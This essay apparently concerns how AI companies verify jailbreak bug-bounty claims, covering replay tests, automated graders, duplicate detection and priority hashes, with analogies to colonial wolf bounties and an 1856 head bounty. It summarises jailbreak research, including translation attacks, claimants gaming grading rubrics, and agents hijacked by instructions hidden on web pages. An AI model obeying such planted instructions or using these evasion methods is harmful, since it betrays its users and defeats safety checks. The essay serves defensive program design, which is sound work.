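Allowing a retest weakens the test. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of passing with ten replays, and this rises to about 28% if the claimant can ask for another ten after failing. A checker who allows a retest could add the new replays to the old ones and require ten successes out of twenty. The checker can also save some work by stopping a round of ten at the fifth success or the sixth failure, since the remaining replays cannot change the result.

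OpenAI does not explain why it chose 50%, but the choice probably makes it easy for engineers to tell whether they have fixed the problem. If an attack used to work half the time and a repair did nothing, the attack would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. For an attack that worked 1% of the time, the engineers would need about 300 failures in a row to be similarly confident.

The main objection is that the rule excludes rare but serious failures. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high and gives the example of a terrorist group that needs a jailbreak to work only once. The rule applies to hijacked agents, though, and OpenAI handles biology jailbreaks separately. A better example would be an attacker who hides instructions on a popular web page. If 100,000 agents read the page and 1%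 follow them, the attacker hijacks 1,000 agents.

OpenAI does make exceptions. The same post quotes programme rules under which the company will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. A claimant could do this fairly easily with a planted secret string, since three leaks in 300 logged runs would show that the attack works and probably succeeds about 1% of the time.

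This answers much of the objection, but OpenAI's announcement gives only the 50% figure, so someone who reads only the announcement may never report an attack that rarely works. OpenAI could mention the exception there too, and say roughly how much harm makes up for a low success rate.

How a jailbreak prompt fails matters. If the model refuses 99 times and then answers correctly, the user can keep asking until the company notices, but a novice who gets 99 wrong answers and one right one may not know which to trust. Sharma and colleagues include reliability in their definition of a universal jailbreak partly because people without training usually cannot check scientific instructions.

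### Grading the answers

After a replay, a grader has to decide whether the resulting text contains the forbidden help. The crudest automated grader looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without them as a success, even if the response contains no forbidden help. A wolf bounty office would make the same mistake if it paid for every scalp that wasn't obviously from another animal.

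Nguyen and colleagues show that a jailbreak's measured success can depend heavily on the grader. They tested eight jailbreak methods, including one that translated requests into rarely spoken languages, on three models. The translation method ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, but last under a language model grader with written scoring instructions, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

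The scoring instructions came from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, the grader rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from one to five, then rescales both ratings to between zero and one and averages them. An answer rated four for being specific and three for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

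A convincing answer can still be wrong, so Anthropic graded the answers in its bounty against rubrics, which listed the points a good answer should contain. Sharma and colleagues first put the ten questions to an unguarded model, one that would answer anything, and built a rubric for each question from the points that often appeared in its answers. An automated grader then counted how many of these points each claimant's answer contained. To pass, an answer needed half the unguarded model's detail, measured as at least half its average score.

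Half is a fairly low bar. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions at that threshold, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave. The researchers told claimants which answers had passed, but not the scores, and allowed one retry.

Even so, according to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rubric. Some claimants changed the question into a nearly harmless one whose answer happened to cover some of the rubric's points. Others obtained very long answers that earned points through volume. Some Iowans exploited the same kind of weakness when they passed off blackbirds as young crows, because the payer was checking for features that worthless birds also had.

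For a later set of automated tests, the researchers also had one model turn disguised answers into plain English and required another to confirm that the text answered the original harmful question. A bounty checker especially needs the second check, because a rubric score does not show whether the claimant changed the question.

### Comparing the answers with the alternatives

Many jailbroken answers are useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating questions into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. The original paper had shown the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb. The full answers that Souly and colleagues obtained were mostly empty or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives. A checker should therefore ask for complete answers, or generate them in the replay.

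"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of whether jailbreaks make models less capable. The first applied 37 jailbreak methods to questions for a model with no safety training, which would have answered without them. The second applied the methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that were best at getting past refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

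Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse ordinary questions about mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%. They counted only the questions the model answered, so refusals did not affect the figure.

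One jailbreak method cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. How often a method got past the refusals did not predict how good the answers were. Accuracy did not fall any less in larger Llama models than in smaller ones.

More recent models do seem to lose less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, including some submitted to the company's bounty. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible, and the strongest jailbreak lowered its accuracy by about 2%. The researchers used the best of ten phrasings of each question, so their figures reflect what a skilled attacker could get.

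These were multiple-choice science questions, which are easier than planning and carrying out a long task. In a preliminary test on an agent task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards fell 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Still, a checker today should not assume that a jailbroken answer is nonsense, though that was a reasonable suspicion in 2024. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

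The checker can test a claim by sending the same prompt to a version of the model without safeguards. If that version also gives a poor answer, the prompt is unlikely to be a serious jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty programme, and the model without safety training gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them. They think the rate was low because participants had so often changed the meaning of the question.

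The comparison with a web search is less exact, because two checkers may disagree about what is easy to find. Checkers could make it more consistent by giving someone an hour to answer the question without AI, then grading that answer with the same rubric. If the jailbroken model scores about the same, it has saved the person an hour at most.

### How often automated graders are wrong

Human experts are expensive, so companies and researchers use language models as graders. Souly and colleagues checked nine automated graders against people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from zero to one, the grader that looked only for refusals scored answers 0.48 too high on average, while the team's own grader scored them 0.01 too high. Later studies, using answers that are harder to grade, have found larger errors even in more careful graders.

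In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 graded answers and agreed with the grader on 234, a fairly good result. When the grader called an answer unsafe, it was right 94.4% of the time, wrongly flagging ten answers. It missed 26 unsafe answers, about 13% of all the unsafe ones.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports worse results on a deliberately difficult sample of 618 answers, most of which were hard for the grader to judge. One person labelled the answers and counted 494 as successful attacks. The grader had identified only 342 of those (69%), and it had also counted as successful 60 answers that the person rejected. Another person might have labelled some answers differently, but an honest claimant could clearly lose money if payment depended on a grader like this one.

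In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers attacked four models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that an automated grader had called harmful. The labellers judged only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. The researchers then tried four other graders on a balanced selection of the answers, and on average these did little better than chance. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, without checking that its instructions would work, so the share of useful answers was probably even lower.

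These graders would have done better on ordinary conversations, which include many obvious refusals. But people seeking a bounty also submit only answers that look like successes, so the sample is a reasonable guide to what a checker receives.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected ten verdicts and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all ten agreed. This lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, though a grader that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. They used only about ten test prompts, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

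A grader's mistakes add up when a claimant makes many attempts. If a prompt works 1% of the time and the grader wrongly passes 5% of failures, a claimant who tries 300 times can expect about three real successes and fifteen false ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a method that generated up to 10,000 answers to a question. It had the highest success rate against one model, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false passes.

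Requiring five successes in ten replays gives some protection against grading mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, ten useless answers would produce five false passes less than once in ten thousand tests. But answers to the same prompt are often alike, so a grader that wrongly passes one may well pass the rest. The checker should therefore read at least one passing answer in full.

### Why most passed reports can be invalid

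If valid reports are rare, most of the reports that an accurate grader passes can still be invalid. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 2% are valid, and the grader passes 95% of the valid reports and 5% of the invalid ones. It will pass 190 valid reports and 490 invalid ones.

Of the 200 valid reports, 190 pass, and so do 490 of the 9,800 invalid ones. If the company paid for all 680, only about 28% of the payments would go to valid reports.

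Story County's wolf bounties probably had the same problem. If the county had hardly any wolves or coyotes, as Errington's observations suggest, even an auditor who was good at telling wolves from dogs would have paid mostly for dogs. Knowing how many wolves lived in the county would have helped the auditor about as much as knowing what a wolf's scalp looked like.

The calculation also shows why replay should come before grading. Suppose replay removes 90% of the invalid reports and none of the valid ones. The grader then receives 200 valid reports and 980 invalid ones. It passes 190 of the valid reports and 49 of the invalid ones, so about 79% of the passed reports are valid, even though the grader hasn't changed. Programmes that admit only experienced researchers probably benefit in the same way, because they start with a higher share of valid reports.

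Adding a second grader with the same error rates would cut the 680 reports to about 205, of which 88% would be valid, but only if the two graders made their mistakes independently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders often make the same mistakes, sometimes almost unanimously. Having a person review the 680 would be better, and is far less work than reading all 10,000.

The ten valid reports that the grader rejected are still mixed in with 9,310 invalid ones. A random check of 500 rejected reports would find at least one of the ten about 40% of the time. The company is more likely to find them by letting claimants appeal, since someone with a working jailbreak has a good reason to do so.

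### Handling dangerous answers

Verifying a jailbreak can mean producing the text that the safeguards are meant to prevent. If the company replays five biology questions ten times each, it could end up with fifty sets of dangerous instructions.

The simplest precaution is to choose questions whose answers would do little harm if they leaked. Sharma and colleagues used questions about weapons that they considered safe to answer. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. Answers like these would fail the web-search test, so the company has to judge the method by whether it gets past the safeguards and assume that it would also work on more dangerous questions. This assumption seems reasonable if the safeguards treat both kinds of question alike, which the company can check.

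A good rubric for a dangerous question summarizes the answer, so rubrics also need to be handled carefully. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants test questions with their rubrics improved the reports, but they could hardly have shared a rubric for making a real weapon.

Sometimes a claimant reports a jailbreak that answered their own question, and the checker can't test it with a safer question. The company should then replay the prompt on a closed system, run the answers through an automated grader first, and show the full text only to the few specialists who need to judge it. It should keep one protected copy in case the claimant disputes the decision, and delete the other copies.

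*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful material to commercial models for grading often led to account suspensions. An outside checker who did this would also be giving the material to another company. Souly and colleagues offer a version of their grader that runs on a single graphics card, so the checker can grade the material in-house.

The danger from a hijacked agent is usually in what it does, so the checker can give it an invented user, a mailbox of made-up messages and payment details that do not work. The attack can then succeed as often as needed without exposing anyone's real information.

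## Preventing the same success from being paid twice

An official who has paid for a wolf's head must make sure nobody can claim payment for it again. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *An Act for killing of Wolves and Crows*, passed in 1704, anyone who brought a wolf's head to a justice of the peace earned two hundred pounds of tobacco. The justice then had to cut out the tongue and cut off the ears "to prevent the deceit of twice or oftner paying for the same".

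A hunter in Maryland brought the whole wolf's head as proof, and the justice cut off its ears so that it could not be used to claim a second bounty.

### Spoiling the token

The Maryland General Assembly's *An Act for Killing of Wolves, Crows, and Squirrels* of 1713 used the same method for smaller animals. It had justices cut the ears off squirrels' heads and the bills off crows' heads. A crow's head earned a reward only if it arrived "with a perfect Bill", so any justice could see that a head without a bill did not qualify, even if a different justice had paid for it. For wolves, the act required only the removal of the tongue, which was a weaker mark because a claimant could say that the tongue had rotted or that a dog had eaten it.

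Later acts were stricter. The Maryland General Assembly's *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, 1748-1751* include a 1751 act that required justices in Frederick County to remove the ears and tongue immediately. In 1797 the Maryland General Assembly's *An Act to encourage the destruction of Wolves and Crows* added a requirement in two other counties to burn the ears, so that they could not be sewn back on. The bounty for an old wolf in those counties was by then thirty dollars.

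*South Carolina's War Against Beasts of Prey, 1693–1790* (Butler, 2020) explains that hunters there at first brought whole heads, and magistrates burned the heads or cut off the ears. From 1733 hunters had to bring "the skin of the head with the ears", and later laws required a fresh scalp with both ears. According to Whiteley, Iowa's territorial law of 1843 also required a scalp with its ears, and the justice destroyed the scalp after certifying the claim. A Washington State law reproduced in *Bounty on Varmints* required each scalp to have two ears, eyeholes and skin to the tip of the nose, presumably so that nobody could cut one scalp in two and claim twice.

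A mark works only if the next official recognises it. Waller and Errington report that the Iowa auditor who saw the same pelt three times had slit its ears the first time. The pelt came back torn to shreds, and its new owner blamed barbed wire. The third time, the ears looked whole, but the auditor smelled glue and gently pulled them apart. Cutting the ears off and burning them would have made the mark harder to disguise.

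Waller and Errington also warned that people could reuse a token in several counties if each county defaced it differently. An official who expected to see slit ears might mistake a punched hole for ordinary damage. CapeLinks' *Cape Cod Wolves, Fifteen Shillings Each* (2006), a short local-history article, describes a related trick in the American colonies, where hunters collected several bounties on one skin because different areas asked for different parts of it. The article names no places or cases, so it is weak evidence that this happened often.

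The statutes at least show how a hunter could have collected two bounties on one wolf. Maryland's 1713 act required only that the tongue be cut out of the head, which left the scalp and ears that South Carolina paid for twenty years later. Few people would have carried a head that far, and the hunter would have had to lie about where the wolf died. The same mismatch between two neighbouring counties would have been a more serious problem.

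Destroying the whole animal would have prevented a second claim, but hunters wanted to keep the fur. Under the Montana Legislature's *Claim for bounty*, a sheriff or deputy checks whether anyone has "severed, punched, patched, or marked" the skin of the head. If not, the officer cuts off that skin, including the ears, and returns the rest of the pelt. The word "patched" suggests that Montana's legislators had heard of tricks like the glued ears.

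Some New England towns displayed the heads. In Providence, Rhode Island, people set them on a fencepost near the meeting-house after collecting the bounty. The historian Jon Coleman, in Commonplace's *Terms of Dismemberment*, interprets the heads as symbols of the settlers' resolve to punish livestock thieves and control their surroundings. Any protection against double claims may have been a side effect, and it was incomplete, since someone could have taken a head down at night and carried it to the next town. Ipswich instead required claimants in 1648 to bring heads to the constable for burial, according to Historic Ipswich.

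### Certificates and account books

Once a justice had spoiled the head, the hunter needed other evidence to get paid, so the justice wrote a certificate. In Frederick County, hunters presented their certificates to the court each November. A certificate was easier to store than a head, but it was also a second proof of the same kill, which someone could forge or try to use twice.

Officials therefore had to cancel the paper too. Rauner Library (2013) describes a New Hampshire receipt from March 1779 for the ten pounds due to Abner Ally for killing a wolf. A hole punched in the receipt shows that the money was paid.

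Some certificates also passed from hand to hand. An 1817 law in the Territory of Missouri, which then included Iowa, made "wildcat certificates" legal tender for all debts, so the person who redeemed one might never have seen the animal. The treasurer could not usefully question that person about the kill and had to rely on the certificate itself.

The Minnesota Legislature's *An Act providing for the payment of bounties* set up a more thorough system in 1867. A justice destroyed the head in front of at least one witness, who signed the certificate. The county auditor exchanged the certificate for a numbered order on the state treasury and recorded the order's date, number and amount and the hunter's name in a book. The state treasurer wrote "Redeemed" and the date on each order when it came in. Once a year the state auditor compared the redeemed orders with a list from each county.

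By making this comparison, the state could catch two orders with the same number, or a forged order that no county had listed. It could not catch a hunter who had got two justices to certify the same head, because each certificate would have led to a genuine order. Officials therefore still had to destroy each head so that no wolf was paid for twice.

Utah now relies even more on records. According to the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *Predators (Coyotes)*, hunters who claim the state's coyote bounty must report each animal through a phone app and no longer need to bring a scalp with ears.

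### Why paying for a jailbreak does not cancel it

An AI company cannot mark or destroy a jailbreak after paying for it, because the claimant still has a copy. A payer can invalidate some other kinds of information. *CrudiTEE* (2024), a proposal for protecting cryptocurrency wallets, includes a bounty for people who have stolen pieces of a wallet's secret key. The thief proves to an automatic payment program that they hold a certain number of pieces. The program pays and immediately invalidates all the current pieces, so the thief cannot collect the bounty and then sell the same pieces to a criminal.

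This works because the wallet's operator can replace the key. An AI company has to repair its safeguards instead, which takes time and may not work completely. Until the repair is finished, every copy of the jailbreak works, and even afterwards a reworded version may succeed.

The company therefore needs a register of what it has paid for. Each entry should include the full text of the report, the time it arrived, the model version, the questions the model answered and the weakness that the jailbreak exploited. The company should also record rejected reports, because someone may submit an improved version of one later. An Iowa auditor did not need to keep track of a scalp after burning it, but a company has to keep its old jailbreaks indefinitely and search them whenever a new one arrives. Few people should have access to the register, because some of the jailbreaks in it may still work.

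### Searching for duplicates

The checker first records when each report arrived, using the company's own clock. A report should count from the moment it contains enough information to replay the jailbreak. Otherwise someone could get priority over later reports by claiming to have a universal jailbreak and working out the details afterward.

Next, a computer searches the register for text identical to the new prompt, ignoring capitalization and spacing, which people can change in seconds. The checker should also keep the prompt as submitted, because small formatting details sometimes affect whether it works.

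A similarity search can find prompts that someone has partly rewritten. One simple method is to count the runs of five consecutive words that two prompts share. If each prompt contains 200 different runs and they share 150, the two contain 250 different runs in total, so the overlap is 150 / 250, or 60%. The checker should first remove the company's test questions, because they would make unrelated reports look alike. Everyone in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme, for example, had to use the same five questions.

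This method misses prompts that someone has translated or thoroughly reworded. To catch those, a language model can convert each prompt into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The computer then looks for the closest lists.

Even a good search produces many false matches. Suppose the register contains 1,000 jailbreaks and 100 new reports arrive, which makes 100,000 pairs to compare. If the search wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false matches, an average of one per new report. A person can check that many, but the company should not automatically reject a report because it matches an earlier one.

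Two prompts can also be nearly identical and still count as different findings. Someone might take a published jailbreak that no longer works and add a sentence that makes it work again. The checker can replay the prompt with and without the new sentence. If it works only with the sentence, the claimant has found something new, even if someone else wrote 95% of the text.

Replay can also help show whether two prompts that look different rely on the same weakness. The checker runs both on the same version of the model and compares which questions they get it to answer and which safeguards they get past. If one gets past the classifier that screens requests and the other gets past the one that screens answers, they probably rely on different weaknesses. If both succeed on the same four questions and fail on the fifth, they may share a weakness, although the fifth question may just be hard.

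The company aims to group reports by cause, meaning the weakness that a single repair would remove. Engineers learn little more from twenty prompts with the same cause than from one, so it makes sense to pay for the cause once. Causes are harder to identify in a language model than in ordinary software, where an engineer can often point to the faulty lines of code. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the company set through training, and engineers can rarely tell which ones are responsible for a jailbreak.

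### The patch test

A patch test avoids this difficulty by using a repair to identify related reports. The engineers fix the weakness behind one report, and the checker reruns all the pending reports on the repaired version. Those that no longer work are candidates for merging with the report that prompted the fix.

After a repair, the checker should rerun pending jailbreaks on the old and new versions at the same time, since a jailbreak can fail by chance. One that works 30% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time (0.7^10). With twenty such reports pending, there is about a 44% chance that at least one will appear to have stopped working even if the repair affected none of them. Rerunning each jailbreak more times makes this less likely.

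A broad repair is a more serious problem. The most extreme repair is to switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for a time. Every pending jailbreak would then stop working, even if they had different causes. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses would have much the same effect on biology jailbreaks. Even Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report increased false alarms during ordinary coding, so it was blocking more than the technique in the report.

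If a company merges every pending report that a repair stops, a broad repair can cause it to merge many unrelated reports. Suppose that 20 of 100 pending reports share a cause with the one the engineers fixed. A narrow repair that stops 95% of the related reports and 5% of the unrelated ones would stop 19 and 4 respectively, so about 83% of the stopped reports would belong together. A broad repair might stop 99% of the related reports and 60% of the unrelated ones, or about 20 and 48, so only about 29% would belong together. A company that merged all of them would refuse to pay for 48 separate findings.

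The company can measure how broad a repair is by trying it on old jailbreaks it knows to be unrelated. If many of them also stop working, the company can learn little about the pending reports from the patch test. The engineers can then build a narrower repair just for the test, even if they prefer to release the broad one. This takes extra work, but relying on the broad repair alone creates a conflict of interest, because the company saves money when it merges reports.

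A repair can also be too narrow, so a prompt that still works afterward does not necessarily have a separate cause. For example, a filter that blocks one phrase will stop the original prompt but not a version that uses a synonym, and the checker might then pay for both.

Running the test in both directions helps. If a narrow repair for report A stops report B, and a narrow repair for B also stops A, they very probably share a cause. If the repair for A stops B but the repair for B leaves A working, that suggests B is a special case of A. B then adds nothing if A arrived first. If B arrived first, the company should probably pay for B at the rate for a narrow jailbreak and pay A's claimant for the rest, because fixing B would have left most of the weakness in place.

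### Deciding who was first

When several reports have the same cause, bounty programs usually pay only for the first valid one. Dividing the reward among everyone who found the weakness independently would encourage people to file under several names. If one honest researcher and one cheat with three accounts split a reward equally by account, the cheat gets 75% of it. Paying every independent finder in full would be worse, because a claimant could pass the jailbreak prompt to friends and collect a share of each payment.

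A company can pay a small amount for a duplicate report that adds something new, such as evidence that the jailbreak also works on another model. This softens the rule against paying for duplicates for an honest researcher who files an hour late.

Hunters had a similar question about when a wolf became theirs. Whiteley suggests that Vermont's penalty for robbing traps also established that a trapped wolf belonged to the trapper, so the first person to reach the magistrate did not automatically deserve the bounty. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, the court decided that chasing a fox did not make it the hunter's property. Similarly, a researcher with a promising idea for a jailbreak should have priority only once they have a prompt that works.

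The company's clock and files can show which report arrived first, but a claimant may not trust them. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a problem of fair exchange. The payer does not want to pay before seeing the flaw, and the finder does not want to reveal it and then go unpaid. After reading a report, the company could say that it already knew about the flaw, and the claimant would have no way to check.

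A claimant can get some protection from a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a text. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find a second text with the same hash.

The claimant writes the full report, adds their name and a long random string, and calculates the hash of all three together. They send the hash to the company or publish it to create a dated record. Later they reveal the report and the random string. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and if it matches, the claimant must have had exactly that report on the earlier date.

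The random string keeps others from guessing the report from its hash. Without it, if the report were one of 1,000 known prompts, someone could hash all 1,000 and see which one matched. The name prevents copying, since a rival who filed the same hash would later have to reveal a report with someone else's name in it.

A hash proves that the claimant had the text, but not that they wrote it or that the jailbreak worked. Someone could also file hundreds of hashes for half-finished ideas and reveal only the one that turned out well, or hold a place in the queue for months without telling the company what they had found. A company that accepts hashes should therefore limit how many each person can file and set a short deadline, perhaps three days, for revealing the report.

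Before opening a bounty, a company could also publish a hash of its description of each weakness it already knows about. If it later rejected a report as known, it could show the matching description to a neutral reviewer, who would check that the company had written it before the claim arrived. This would cost almost nothing and would address the suspicion that companies learn of a weakness from a report and then claim they already knew about it.

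Breidenbach and colleagues automated the whole exchange for smart contracts, small programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and can hold and pay out money. Their system, Hydra, runs several independently written versions of the same program side by side. If someone finds an input that makes the versions disagree, the program pays the finder and shuts down. Nobody has to judge claims, and the first valid one is certain to be paid. The team funded a working example with $3,000.

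Claims on a blockchain are visible to other users before they take effect, so a rival can copy one or submit their own and get it processed first. Hashing the claim hides the flaw, but not the fact that someone is about to make a claim. A rival who had found the same flaw but not reported it would then know to hurry. Hydra therefore uses what Breidenbach and colleagues call Submarine Commitments, which hide the claim among ordinary transactions until it is too late for a rival to claim first.

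An AI company with a private inbox is less exposed to this. The main risk is that someone who reads incoming reports passes one to a friend, who files it under their own name. The original claimant would still have the earlier timestamp, unless the friend filed while the company was waiting for missing details. Filing a hash of the complete report at the start would protect the claimant during that wait.

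### Several companies and old jailbreaks

A claimant may report one jailbreak to three companies because it works on all their models. Each company can reasonably pay, since each has something to fix. Wolf bounties offer a precedent. In 1668, Ipswich promised forty shillings on top of the colony's bounty for a wolf killed within two and a half miles of the meeting-house. A hunter could properly collect both payments for one wolf because the town had knowingly added to the colony's bounty.

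Each company should check a report against its own register and ignore what other companies have paid, unless its rules provide otherwise. It could ask claimants to disclose their other reports, mainly so the companies can coordinate repairs. Otherwise, the company that received the report would fix the problem while the others remained exposed.

Non-disclosure agreements make this harder. A participant in OpenAI's biology programme who finds that a jailbreak also works on Claude might not be free to tell Anthropic. OpenAI could allow participants to report the prompt privately to other affected companies. This would not make the prompt public, and the other companies have just as much reason to keep it secret.

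Two companies that sell access to the same model may receive claims for the same weakness. If a bank builds a chatbot on Claude, a jailbreak of the chatbot may just be a jailbreak of Claude. Anthropic would then have to fix it, and a claimant who collected from both companies would be paid twice for one weakness. But if the bank's own instructions caused the failure, the bank should pay. The checker can test for this by replaying the prompt on Claude without those instructions.

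People also submit old public jailbreaks as new reports. The checker can search forums and research papers as well as the register, and look at the claimant's account logs. Someone who developed a prompt has usually tried versions that failed, while someone who copied it may succeed on the first try. A lack of failed attempts suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since the claimant could have done the early work on another account or another company's model.

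Whether a company should pay for a copied jailbreak depends on what it wants to buy. If it is paying for new methods, a prompt copied from a forum does not qualify. If it wants to hear about any jailbreak that works, as Anthropic did for those related to biological weapons, it should pay the first person to report the prompt.

A jailbreak that the company has fixed may start working again after an update. The company ought to pay something to a claimant who reports this, even though the method is old, because the failure is new and the company's register wrongly lists the problem as fixed. The company could avoid most of these payments by running every jailbreak in the register against each new model before release.

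### Ten reports and three payments

Suppose that for each new weakness, a company pays $5,000 to the first person who submits a valid report. Claimants may file a hash of their report to hold their place, but must reveal the full report within 72 hours. Ten reports arrive in one week, and every prompt works when the checker replays it on that week's model.

| Report | What arrived | Decision |
|---|---|---|
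| 1 | A hash on Monday at 8:00; the report on Friday at 10:00 | Duplicate of 3 |
| 2 | A message without a prompt on Monday at 9:00; the prompt on Wednesday at 15:00 | Duplicate of 5 |
| 3 | A complete report on Monday at 14:00 | Pay |
| 4 | The text of report 3 with different spacing, on Tuesday at 10:00 | Duplicate of 3 |
| 5 | A hash on Tuesday at 12:00; the report on Thursday at 9:00 | Pay |
| 6 | A thorough rewording of report 3, on Tuesday at 16:00 | Duplicate of 3 |
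| 7 | A complete report on Wednesday at 11:00 | Duplicate of 5 |
| 8 | A prompt from a public forum, already in the register, on Thursday at 13:00 | Recycled |
| 9 | A complete report on Thursday at 17:00, which another company has already paid for | Pay |
| 10 | A prompt that unlocks only some of the questions in report 9, on Friday at 9:00 | Duplicate of 9 |

The exact search catches reports 4 and 8. Report 6 shares few word sequences with report 3, but the search by meaning places them close together. To check the match, the engineers build a narrow repair for the jailbreak in report 3, which also stops the ones in reports 1, 4 and 6. A narrow repair for report 6 also stops the jailbreak in report 3, so the checker merges reports 3 and 6.

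The claimant for report 1 filed its hash six hours before report 3 arrived and would have won the $5,000 by revealing the report before Thursday at 8:00. The claimant revealed it 26 hours late, so the report counts from Friday. The checker also has to hold the payment for report 3 until Thursday's deadline, in case report 1 turns out to describe the same weakness.

The engineers' narrow repair for report 5 also stops reports 2 and 7. Report 7 was the first of the three that the company could read, and its claimant may feel cheated, but the hash shows that the claimant behind report 5 had the full text on Tuesday. Report 2 has the earliest message but gets no credit for that, because the message contained nothing to replay.

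On Friday afternoon the company releases a broad repair that stops the jailbreaks in reports 3, 9 and 10, among others. This isn't enough reason to merge reports 3 and 9, because the repair also stops 12 of 20 unrelated jailbreaks from the register. The narrow repair for report 3 had left the jailbreak in report 9 working, and report 9 has no close match in the register. The checker therefore pays $5,000 for report 9 as a separate weakness, and the other company's payment doesn't affect that decision.

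A narrow repair for report 9 also stops report 10 from working, but a narrow repair for report 10 leaves report 9 working on the remaining questions. Report 10 is therefore a special case of the broader weakness in report 9, which someone else reported sixteen hours earlier. The company pays $15,000 in total, for reports 3, 5 and 9, and enters all ten reports in the register.

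## Checking identity and severity: the payments for heads in Washington Territory

A clerk can count tokens correctly and prevent their reuse, and still not know who or what the claimant killed. With wolf bounties, a county lost a few dollars each time it paid for the wrong animal. In 1856 the authorities in Washington Territory paid for killing people, and the amount depended on who the dead person was.

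### The agreement with Patkanim

The war around Puget Sound began in 1855, months after Native leaders signed a treaty ceding the land from Elliott Bay, where Seattle stands, to the British border. In October, Native fighters killed eight settlers near White River, and in January 1856 they attacked Seattle. Phelps, a lieutenant on the warship Decatur, helped defend the town. In his 1881 *Reminiscences of Seattle, Washington Territory, and the U. S. Sloop-of-War Decatur*, he blamed the war on settlers who had seized land reserved for Native people, driven them from their fisheries, and shot or hanged some of them.

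Governor Isaac Stevens told the legislature that month that there should be no more treaties and that extermination should follow, according to *Washington Indian Wars Continue, 1856-1858*, Access Genealogy's reprint of the historian Hubert Howe Bancroft's narrative. But Stevens also wanted Native allies, and Patkanim, the leader of the Snoqualmie, offered to fight for him.

Phelps reports that the territorial authorities agreed to pay Patkanim eighty dollars for the head of every chief his people killed and twenty for the head of anyone "of lesser note". His men would deliver the heads to the Decatur, which would send them to Olympia, the capital, "to be counted and recorded". Several consignments reached the ship in February.

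Bancroft's narrative accounts for four heads. On February 8 Patkanim set out to attack a camp near the falls of the Snoqualmie River, and he captured everyone in it. All the prisoners were Snoqualmie except three Klickitat men, who had come to recruit the Snoqualmie for the other side. Patkanim tried the prisoners himself. One of the Klickitat gave evidence that convicted the other two, and Patkanim released him and the Snoqualmie. Patkanim's men hanged the two convicted men, cut off their heads and sent the heads to Olympia.

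Patkanim then went to White River to attack Leschi, a Nisqually leader whom the government badly wanted to capture. Meany's 1924 biographical article *Chief Patkanim* reprints a report of the fight from Olympia's newspaper, the *Pioneer and Democrat*. Patkanim was certain that his men had killed eight people, including one chief. He took only two heads because the other six bodies lay across a stream, and he thought it unwise to cross with about sixty men when Leschi had at least 150.

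On April 3 Patkanim came aboard the Decatur on his way home from Olympia, where he had gone with 175 of his own people and 75 allies to collect the money. For the four heads in Bancroft's narrative, he would have received $80 if officials had treated them as those of ordinary people, or $320 if they had accepted all four as chiefs. Either sum is small for a party of 250, so there may have been more heads. The party may also have been collecting wages, since Meany found a muster roll listing Patkanim as captain of a company of 81. Meany adds that they received money, blankets and other goods.

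### What the officials could check

Officials could check fairly well whether heads were delivered and how many there were. The Decatur's officers, who did not work for Patkanim, saw the heads arrive. If the officers kept a list, officials in Olympia could have compared it with their own count and noticed any head lost or added on the way. Patkanim also handed over the heads weeks before he was paid, so he could not easily present one twice.

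Neither count showed who the dead were, whether they had fought against the settlers, or whether they were chiefs, and the heads did not show how they had died. Two of the four heads came from prisoners, and the man who judged them stood to be paid for their deaths. Bancroft's narrative mentions only one witness, a fellow prisoner who escaped hanging by testifying. An Indian agent and two other white men had set out with Patkanim, so officials could at least have questioned them about the trial, but Phelps does not mention anyone doing so.

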